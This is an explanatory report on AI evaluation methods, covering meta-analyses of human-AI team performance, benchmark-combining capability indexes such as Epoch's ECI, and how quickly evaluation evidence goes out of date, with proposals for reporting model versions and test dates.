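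Hölbling and colleagues' tests for publication bias gave conflicting results. Egger's test showed signs that small studies reported different effects from larger ones ($p$ = 0.018), but trim-and-fill added no missing studies. They concluded that the risk of bias was low, but it would be safer to call it unclear, because trim-and-fill often fails to detect missing studies when true effects vary, and 12 effects are barely enough for either test.

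### Teams of people and AI

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis compared human-AI teams with people and AI working alone, using experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, teams beat people working alone by 0.64, which the researchers call augmentation. But teams did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 (interval 0.07 to 0.39 worse), so they did not achieve synergy, which would mean beating both. Many readers concluded that adding a person to an AI system makes it worse.

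Most of the variation in synergy between experiments reflected real differences rather than chance (I-squared was 97.7%). When people alone were better than the AI alone, the team did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.46. When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone, with an effect size of −0.54. One set of experiments found both results using the same design and an AI of the same accuracy. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the team 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the team 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. A manager should therefore first find out whether people or the AI are better at the task, since the average effect of −0.23 is wrong for both cases.

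The experiments may not have given human–AI teams a fair chance to perform well. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined all 74 papers in the analysis and found that most experiments left out features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether their answers were right. Synergy appeared somewhat higher in experiments with such feedback, but the evidence is tentative.

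Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since built a self-updating successor to their earlier meta-analysis, in which AI agents find the studies, extract the numbers and rerun the analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) reports results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Teams of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again fell short of the better of the two, by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52). This is good evidence that the earlier pattern was not limited to older AI. The intervals for the old and new estimates of this shortfall overlap widely, so the results aren't evidence that teamwork has got worse.

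I-squared was about 93% for both results, so the new averages are no better at predicting the result in a single workplace. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. They also gained more over people alone when the AI explained its answers, whereas explanations had made no significant difference in 2024. The analysis tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, so both findings would need to be confirmed in controlled experiments.

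The synergy estimate also uses only a small part of the evidence, since 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone. For augmentation, smaller experiments had larger reported effects (Egger's test, $p$ < 0.001), but trim-and-fill again added no missing results. The search excluded unpublished work, so the true gain over people alone may be smaller than 0.53.

Automation adds uncertainty. A second AI agent, using a model from a different company, checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. Its decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the extracted data. By the rule of three, finding no errors in 30 papers is compatible with errors in up to about 10% of all the papers, and the second agent may miss some of the same errors as the first.

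## Combining many benchmarks into one capability scale

Unlike a meta-analysis, a capability index combines tests of different things, such as coding and science, into one number for how capable a model is in general.

### Averages and rankings

The simplest index is an average. In the invented example below, three models take the same three tests. The last column shows the average after rescaling each test so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest 100.

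| Model | Coding | Science | Hard maths | Average | Average after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 6% | 55.3% | 42 |
| B | 70% | 85% | 4% | 53.0% | 44 |
| C | 60% | 82% | 12% | 51.3% | 60 |

Model A has the highest plain average and model C the lowest. Rescaling the scores reverses this order. Leaving out the coding test also reverses it, with averages of 47% for C, 44.5% for B and 38% for A. The maths test hardly affects the plain average because all three models scored low on it, even though C solved twice as many problems as A. Rescaling gives every test the same influence, including any test on which the differences are mostly due to chance.

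Rank aggregation avoids the choice of scale by combining the order of the models on each test and ignoring the size of the gaps. Here it produces no winner, because each model comes first, second and third once, so all three have an average rank of 2. Counting head-to-head wins doesn't produce one either, because A beats B on two of the three tests, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings can avoid all such problems. His theorem is about voters and candidates, but it applies equally to benchmarks and models. If there are at least three models, no rule that turns every possible set of benchmark rankings into one overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

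- If every benchmark puts one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how the benchmarks rank those two.
- No single benchmark always decides the result.

Average ranks break the second condition, because adding or removing one model can reorder two others. If C's developer withdraws it, A's average rank becomes 1.33 and B's becomes 1.67, so A now leads B although neither model's scores have changed.

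The theorem matters less if benchmarks mostly agree. If one underlying ability determined every score, all benchmarks would rank the models in the same order. An index can also use the size of the gaps between models' scores, which rankings omit, but it then needs a way to compare a 6-point gap on a hard maths test with a 30-point gap on a coding test.

### The Rosetta Stone method

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate how gaps on different tests compare by putting models and benchmarks on a single scale. Their formula for the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

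$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope is steep if the benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

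On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has 2.65. On a benchmark with slope 2 and difficulty 2.0, the formula predicts that GPT-4 would score $\sigma(2 \times (1.60-2.0))$, or about 31%, and GPT-5 would score $\sigma(2 \times (2.65-2.0))$, or about 79%. The gap would be much smaller on a far easier or far harder benchmark with the same slope.

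| Benchmark difficulty | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.1% | 99.5% | 3.4 points |
| 2.0 | 31.0% | 78.6% | 47.6 points |
| 4.0 | 0.8% | 6.3% | 5.5 points |

All three gaps correspond to the same difference in capability, 1.05 units, but a plain average would count the middle one about ten times as heavily as the others.

The formula can also be used to compare models that have never taken the same test. For example, an old and a new benchmark might both have a slope of 2. An early model scores 50% on the old one, a recent model scores 50% on the new one, and a third model scores 88% on the old one and 12% on the new one. The third model is therefore 1 unit more capable than the early model and 1 unit less capable than the recent one, so the recent model is 2 units more capable than the early one, although both scored 50%. The comparison depends entirely on the third model.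 If that model had seen answers to the old test during training, the estimate of 2 units would be too high.

Real comparisons need many such links. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores in a complete table. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Such models do little to connect one benchmark to another. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which use consistent settings, and the rest came from outside sources. If a model had several scores under different settings, Ho and colleagues used the highest, which favours models tested under more settings.

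To fit the formula, software starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty for extreme values. This takes a few seconds. The software doesn't use information about when a model came out or how much computing power went into it, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

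### Why the scale needs an anchor

The scores alone can't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, because the differences between them stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope doesn't change the predictions either. Ho and colleagues therefore fix one benchmark, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning called WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. That leaves 179 capabilities, 37 difficulties and 37 slopes to estimate, or 253 numbers in all. Using a different benchmark as the anchor changed the results very little.

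Epoch AI applies the same approach to continuously updated data in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. As with degrees Celsius, differences between scores are meaningful but ratios aren't, so GPT-5's 20-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet doesn't mean it is 15% more capable.

The scale is linear by design, so a rise from 100 to 110 is in theory as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores about as well as the sigmoid, so the data give little evidence about the exact shape. Many people felt that the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was larger than the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but on the scale the first is about 0.6 units and the second about 1.0. Ho and colleagues suggest that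 the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the second step feel smaller, but they also consider the estimates for early models especially unreliable.

### Item response theory

Researchers in educational testing have long used almost the same formula for individual exam questions. In item response theory, the probability that model $m$ answers item $i$ correctly is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big)$$

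The model's ability is $\theta_m$, the item's difficulty is $b_i$, and the item's discrimination, $a_i$, is how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. (The earlier mixed model for benchmark scores is a version of this in which every item has the same discrimination.) Ho and colleagues use whole benchmarks in place of items because item-level results are unavailable for many benchmarks and because the team wanted to cover as wide a range of difficulty as possible.

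Combining whole benchmarks makes the result depend on how their creators grouped the questions. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, although the questions and answers are the same. In the example with three models, splitting the maths test in two would move C ahead of B in the plain average. Ordinary least squares also counts every score equally, whether it comes from 40 questions or several thousand. Using item-level data avoids both problems because each answer counts once.

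Item-level data also help find faulty questions. If strong models fail an item more often than weak ones do, its discrimination is negative, and the official answer may be wrong.

Batzner and colleagues fitted an item response model to the three datasets for which their collection had individual answers. They found that the items in Wordle Arena, a word game, were generally harder than those in GPQA Diamond and varied more in difficulty. They conclude that GPQA Diamond may go quickly from hard to saturated, while Wordle Arena should keep producing items that challenge new models. Average scores could not have shown this, because a benchmark with a few very hard items can have the same average as one with many moderately hard items. But few evaluators publish individual answers, so most published results can't be analysed this way.

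### Fit and validation

The formula's predictions are typically off by about 10 percentage points. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it explains an average of 71% of the variation between models, and on those with more than 40 it explains 81%. One number per model accounts for most of the variation in scores, but a 10-point error is larger than many of the score differences that developers advertise.

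A harder test is whether the scale predicts something it was not fitted to. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a person would need. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models METR had tested, and then predicted the rest:

$$\text{time horizon} = e^{3.69\,C_m - 4.58}$$

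The predictions explained 85% of the variation. By this formula, GPT-5's time horizon is about 48 times as long as GPT-4's. Eighteen individual benchmarks had enough data for the same test, and the median one explained 62%. Six explained more than the combined scale did, but each had at most 13 models to compare.

The 85% probably overstates how well the scale predicts time horizons for models of the same age. Capabilities and time horizons have both risen quickly, and any two quantities that rise together over several years will be strongly correlated. A harder test would be to use the scale to predict which of two models released in the same month has the longer time horizon. METR's tasks are also mostly software work, so the result doesn't show that the scale predicts performance in law or medicine.

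The estimated rate of progress hardly depends on which benchmarks are included. Ho and colleagues refitted the scale 100 times, randomly dropping some of the benchmarks each time. The median rate was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 in the main analysis, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64.

They also looked for signs that developers tune their models to well-known tests. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that developers had publicly reported than on those they had not. This is less than three months of progress, and chance could explain it. With only nine benchmarks in the first group and ten in the second, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of openly available models tune more aggressively than others. If so, the index would make these models look closer to the best closed models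 than they are.

### Specialised models

A single number works badly for models with uneven abilities. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Epoch AI looked for a second pattern in the scores and found one, which it called "Claudiness", that separates models with strong coding but weak vision and maths from the rest.

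Epoch AI now also publishes separate indexes for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives these values for two leading models:

| Model | General index | Maths | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |

A company choosing a coding assistant by the general index alone would have picked the weaker model for coding, and greater certainty about the index wouldn't have helped. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, after Epoch AI had revised its method, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put the probability that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1 at 99%. That figure is about general capability, so Fable 5.1 could still be better at software engineering.

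The choice of tests can also change the order of the leading models. In November, Heute's *Claudes neues KI-Modell Fable 5.2 stürmt an die Spitze* reported that a rival index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 59 and GPT-6 Astra at 57. Epoch AI, however, gave Astra a 72% chance of being the more capable model. Both indexes put Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of these two. Buyers can therefore be fairly confident that Fable 5.2 leads them, but they have little reason to prefer Astra or Opus 5.5 on general capability alone.

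### Weak data

The outside scores come from different set-ups, and a change of harness alone moved LLaMA 65B's MMLU score between 48.8% and 63.7%. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, that gap is about 0.3 units, or more than six months of progress at the leading edge. One such error will move a model's estimate much less if the model has ten scores, but it could matter a lot if the model has only four, the minimum for the ECI. Developers may also report only their models' best results. Epoch AI reduces this problem by running its own tests and by collecting scores from independent leaderboards, which publish poor results as well as good ones.

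New benchmarks cause a different problem, because few models do well on them at first. If GPT-5 scores 2% on a new benchmark, the formula gives a difficulty of about 4.6 with a slope of 2 and about 3.6 with a slope of 4. Low scores from other models do little to settle which slope is right. At 0.55 units a year, the two estimates differ by almost two years of progress. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are somewhat too high, so a forecast based on them would probably predict that models will solve these benchmarks later than they do.

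Perfect scores are also a problem, because the sigmoid never reaches 100%. Analysts can replace 100% with a slightly lower number, but the choice of number may matter. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, a score of 99.9% implies a capability about 1.2 units higher than a score of 99%, which is more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Tim H (2026) criticises the current version of the index on this point in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

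Barry (2026) introduced that version in November 2026, in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, to give better-justified margins of error and allow direct comparisons between models, such as the 72% for Astra and Opus 5.5. For models stronger than GPT-4, the change moved scores by only about 1 point on average. Scores also shift when new results arrive, because Epoch AI refits the whole scale each time. Astra's score was 166 when Lee wrote and 169 in November, so a score quoted from the index needs a date.

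### Latest values and rate of change

Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, set a record of 174. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it soon afterwards. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch AI found that the best score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, Fable 5.2's 5-point lead over the previous record is about four months of progress. The new record is above the trend, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is a single data point.

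Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers began to concentrate on reasoning models. Ho and colleagues found the same acceleration in their data, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. These two results use much the same scores and method, so they don't confirm each other. METR's time horizons, a more independent check, show a smaller acceleration of 40% in October 2024.

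Ho and colleagues also tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data. It usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but it also raised an alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. Even if it detected every real acceleration, an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. An alarm alone therefore justifies looking for other evidence but doesn't establish an acceleration. The historical break is more convincing than a single alarm because time horizons also began growing faster that year.

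The index is less reliable for identifying the leading model at a given moment. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the leader has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks. At 14 points a year, the best score rises by only about 2 points in seven weeks. Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025 was 151.5 to 158.4, almost 7 points wide. Some of the 17 changes may therefore have been due to errors in the estimates.

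The index is better used to study long-term trends, because individual benchmarks reach their ceiling too soon to show them. Ho and colleagues used their scale to estimate how quickly training methods improve. Their central estimate is that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. But this depends on how much capability rises with computing power within one family of models, and estimates from three generations of Meta's Llama models ranged from no reduction to a 50-fold reduction. Even a long series of capability scores can't settle that question without better data on training.

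Buyers can also use the index to quickly rule out models that are far behind. A gap of 20 points, like the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, is much larger than the usual errors and is likely to show up on most kinds of task. For models within a few points of each other, buyers will learn more from a domain index or a trial on their own work. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, were about level on the index but 17 points apart on the tasks Hong graded by hand.

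## How quickly evaluation evidence goes out of date

A rigorous study can take a year or two from design to publication, while developers replace their leading models within months. Even fast publication may not help. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) describes a paper that appeared three days after acceptance, when the newest model it tested was already about 287 days old.

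Wording a result too broadly can make it go out of date sooner. A paper that says "large language models" score 68% on a certain test may be wrong by the time people read it, whereas the statement that GPT-4o scored 68% on that test in September 2024 will remain true.

### Evaluation lag in medical research

Evaluation lag is the time between a model's release and the publication of a study that tests it. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured it using 11,628 records from PubMed, an index of medical research, dated January 2023 to June 2026. Only 84 of the records were randomised controlled trials. The lag of a study, in quarters of a year, is

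$$\lambda = q - \max_f r_f(q)$$

$q$ is the quarter of publication, and $r_f(q)$ is the quarter of the latest release in model family $f$ up to $q$. A family is a line of related models, such as GPT-4. If a study names several families, the formula uses the one with the most recent release. The software searched only titles and abstracts for model names, so it could calculate a lag for only 5,775 records.

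The average lag rose from 1.33 quarters in early 2023 to 6.08 in the second quarter of 2026, or from about four months to 18. Some of this rise was inevitable, because a family that gets no new releases ages by one quarter every quarter. Bin Tareaf and colleagues therefore estimated what would have happened if researchers had kept studying the same mix of families as in 2023. The lag would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter and reached 10.92. It actually grew by 0.329, so the share of the drift that researchers offset by moving to newer models was

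$$1 - \frac{0.329}{0.753} \approx 56\%$$

with a 95% interval from 50% to 65%. They would have had to offset all of it to keep the lag constant.

Randomised trials were further behind than most other kinds of study. The median trial named a model family whose latest release was seven quarters old, compared with one quarter for the median preprint. Of the 58 trials with a measurable lag, 36 (62%) had tested a discontinued family (one with no new release since the start of 2024), compared with only 16% of preprints.

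Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the trials' lag mainly to the choice of model rather than to how long trials take. Their evidence is that the other 22 trials, which named a model family still in development, lagged by almost the same amount as other studies (a difference of 0.02 quarters, with an interval from −0.50 to 0.55). If they are right, the problem is easier to fix, because choosing a newer model is easier than shortening a trial.

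Bin Tareaf and colleagues acknowledge that 22 trials are too few to rule out some effect of trial length. More seriously, their measure can barely detect one. Suppose a model family has releases in the first, fourth and eighth quarters. A trial tests the first version, a preprint tests the third, and both come out in the ninth quarter. Both get a lag of one quarter, although the version in the trial is eight quarters old. A long trial may also begin with a current family that the developer abandons before the results appear, and the analysis would attribute the resulting lag to the choice of model. The study is good evidence that trials report on older systems, but weak evidence about why.

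The 62% may also be too high because the study counts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 as one family, but ChatGPT is a product that has run on many models. A 2025 trial whose abstract mentions only "ChatGPT" could have used GPT-4o.

Half of the 58 trials gave no version, access date or similar detail in the title or abstract, a higher share than for any other type of empirical study. Some probably gave it in the full text. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026) read 74 full reports of medical trials for *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* and found that only 23.0% fully reported the version. Their standard was strict, since reports also had to include details such as whether the version had changed during the trial.

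### Distance from the best available model

A model's age is a crude measure, because a developer may release a strong model and a weak one on the same day. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measure the gap in capability instead. They subtract the Epoch Capabilities Index score of the best model in a paper from that of the best model available when the researchers ran their tests. With the help of an AI model, they found 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields.

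Gringras and Salahshoor could calculate the gap for 12,668 papers. The median was 10.45 points, roughly half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and it was growing by about 4 points a year. Some gap is expected, because researchers can't test anything better than the best available model. Gringras and Salahshoor accept this and ask readers to focus on the gap's size.

The size depends on when the researchers ran their tests, but only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave a date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication, and then tried other assumptions.

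| Date of testing | Median gap in index points |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be the day of publication | 14.84 |
| Assumed to be 180 days earlier | 10.45 |
| Assumed to be 365 days earlier | 3.83 |
| Stated in the paper (746 papers only) | 3.52 |

The best score on the index rose by about 12.5 points a year over this period, so 3.52 points is a little over three months of progress. This is the best estimate of how far behind the models were on the day of testing, but the 746 papers may not be typical. Medical papers stated a date much more often than coding papers (28% compared with 5%), and researchers who record dates may be more careful to use recent models. Still, the gap for the full set is almost as small if testing usually happened a year before publication. Much of the 10.45 points may therefore come from the delay before publication rather than a poor choice of model.

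The top row of the table is more relevant to readers because it approximates the gap on the day a paper appears, about 14 months of progress.

These figures also depend on how Gringras and Salahshoor classify models identified only as "ChatGPT". They normally assume GPT-3.5. When they instead guessed the model from the publication date, the median gap fell from 10.45 to 9.01.

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts (interval 47.3% to 57.9%) draw a conclusion about AI or language models in general instead of the models tested. Two people labelled 231 papers, and the researchers used those labels to correct an AI model's judgements of the rest. With only one person's labels, the estimate would be 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on whose labels were used, so "about half" is a fair summary. Some of these general claims are justified. A paper that tests a dozen leading models has much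 better grounds for one than a paper that tests a single old model, but the audit counts them the same way.

Gringras and Salahshoor also warn that a study's conclusions aren't necessarily wrong because it tested models that were behind the best models available. They did not repeat any of the studies with newer models, so they can't say how many conclusions would change. They expected papers with negative conclusions to have tested models further behind the best, but found no evidence of this. Weaker models therefore don't seem to explain why some papers report failure and others success.

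### Findings that age quickly and findings that last

Findings that AI can't do a task usually go out of date fastest. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, for example, rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. If each new generation of models has a 30% chance of solving a task that the previous one couldn't, a reported failure has a 49% chance of still holding after two generations and a 24% chance after four. Some reported failures were unreliable from the start because the researchers hadn't elicited the model's full ability.

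Other failures last because a better model doesn't remove their cause. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) repeated a 2025 test in which a model writes diary-like entries about a real person's life. Researchers gave two 2026 models the same inputs, including a template, some sample entries and a quotation for the day. Both models' entries failed a fact check on all 60 sampled days, as the old entries had. The inputs contained little information about what had happened on those days, so a more capable model still had to invent most of it or decline to write.

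Evidence that AI can do a task lasts much longer. Once one model has done the task under sound test conditions, it will always be true that AI can do it. But a particular service may get worse. *Same Name, Moving Target* (Zhang, 2026) cites a test of identifying prime numbers on which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June 2023 versions. Sometimes users can't see that a service has changed. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of how well models apply rules with exceptions, reports that several results did not replicate six weeks later with the same prompt and harness, although the provider had announced no new version. One of the original results came from only 11 cases, so chance may partly explain the difference.

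A flaw in a test lasts as long as people use the test. For example, a wrong answer key affects the scoring of every model tested.

Iacono suggests that findings about people and institutions, such as how much students trust AI, often age more slowly than capability scores. He presents this as an unvalidated proposal, and the evidence is mixed. METR found that AI slowed experienced software developers down in early 2025, but thinks it was probably helping them more by early 2026, so the size of the effect seems to have changed within a year. The developers' mistaken belief that AI was saving them time may last longer, because it reflects how well people judge their own work. People will probably also keep leaving out symptoms when they describe an illness to a chatbot, but a newer model might ask about them.

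### Reporting the version and the date

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI. It covers the model's identity, how it compares with others in its family, its settings and tools, and whether the conclusion matches the evidence. They want journals to reject a paper without review if it lacks any of three core items:

- the exact model version
- whether the paper's claim is about the best available models, models in ordinary use or one particular tier
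- whether the model's reasoning mode was on, if it has one.

This would take about two sentences in most papers and would fill a gap, since only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was on.

The checklist's three core items don't include the date of testing. A separate specification of the checklist would reject papers that omit the version or the date, and Gringras and Salahshoor have not yet reconciled the two rules. The date should be a core item, because without it readers can't work out how far behind a model was, and a provider can change a model without changing its name. Researchers also seem more likely to omit the date than the version. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a study of 159 papers in leading medical journals, of which 96.9% gave the model version but only 50.9% gave the date of use.

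A checklist may have little effect if nobody enforces it. CONSORT-AI, a checklist for trials, already asks trial reports to state the AI system's version. Of the 74 reports that Ko and colleagues read, nine cited CONSORT-AI, but reporting of the version was not significantly better in those nine than in the rest. Nine reports are too few to show that the checklist has no effect, but the result suggests that journals need to check compliance themselves.

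### Trials with a replaceable model

Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that trials could treat the model as a replaceable part, so that the findings outlast any one release. Platform trials in medicine are similar in that they can add new treatments and drop old ones under a single protocol. In *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) recommend drawing on this design for AI that predicts patients' risks, but consider their framework insufficient for language models. In *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025) go further and propose trials in which a language model keeps learning while researchers monitor it continuously.

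Replacing the model during a trial makes the results for each version less precise. In the earlier example of a trial with 196 people in each group, the 95% margin on a ten-point gain was about 7 points. If the researchers replace the model three times, at equal intervals, each of the four versions has only 49 people in each group and a margin of about 14 points. The trial can still show whether people benefit from having the latest model, which is useful to a hospital that will keep updating its software, but it can't show that the next version will be safe.

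An AI system whose underlying model can be replaced needs to be checked each time that model changes. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026) evaluates TrialGPT 2.0, a system that matches patients to clinical trials, and recommends treating any substantial change to the underlying model as a new version, which hospitals would have to validate locally before using.

### Re-running old tests

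For computer-based tests, repeating part of the old study is often cheaper. Iacono recommends that researchers choose a small set of cases in advance, such as difficult or safety-critical ones, and run them on the next model. He examined 40 papers and found only three in which any of the tests had clearly been repeated on a newer model. He chose the 40 papers by hand, so the rate across all such papers could be quite different.

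Repeating only the questions that an old model got wrong can make a new model look better than it is. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly and gets 50 wrong. If researchers give it those 50 questions again, it will get about 25 right, although nothing has changed. A new model that gets 25 of them right may therefore be no better than the old one. To avoid this, researchers can include questions that the old model answered correctly, or run both models again on the same questions.

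The second option is often impossible because the old model is gone. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) found that ten of the 15 models it named were no longer available in August 2026. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026), which repeated an earlier study, had to finish its runs with one Claude model before the model's retirement date. Publishing the old model's answer to every item would at least allow a paired comparison later. Openly available models avoid the problem because researchers can keep their own copies.

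Studies of people are harder to repeat. METR's second experiment lost developers who didn't want to work without AI. Some who took part ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

### Living reviews

A living review, like the one of AI in mathematics lessons, can keep readers from mistaking old results for current ones. Reviews particularly need updating, since 65% of those with a measurable lag in the PubMed study named only discontinued model families. Bin Tareaf and colleagues have published the software behind their study so that others can regenerate it. But if every trial so far has tested older models, updating a review more often won't make its evidence current.

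Reviewers also need to use the model version and date of each test in their analysis. Zhang criticises a meta-analysis of language models in mental health because "GPT-4" referred to several models over the period the meta-analysis covered. *Authors' Reply* (Johnson, Leung and Chan, 2026) responds that treatments in health reviews are rarely identical and that the meta-analysis recorded the version and test date where studies reported them. Such variation is normal, but language models have mostly improved over time, so an average over more than three years of studies probably understates what current models can do. Analysts could use the recorded dates to test whether accuracy rises over time.
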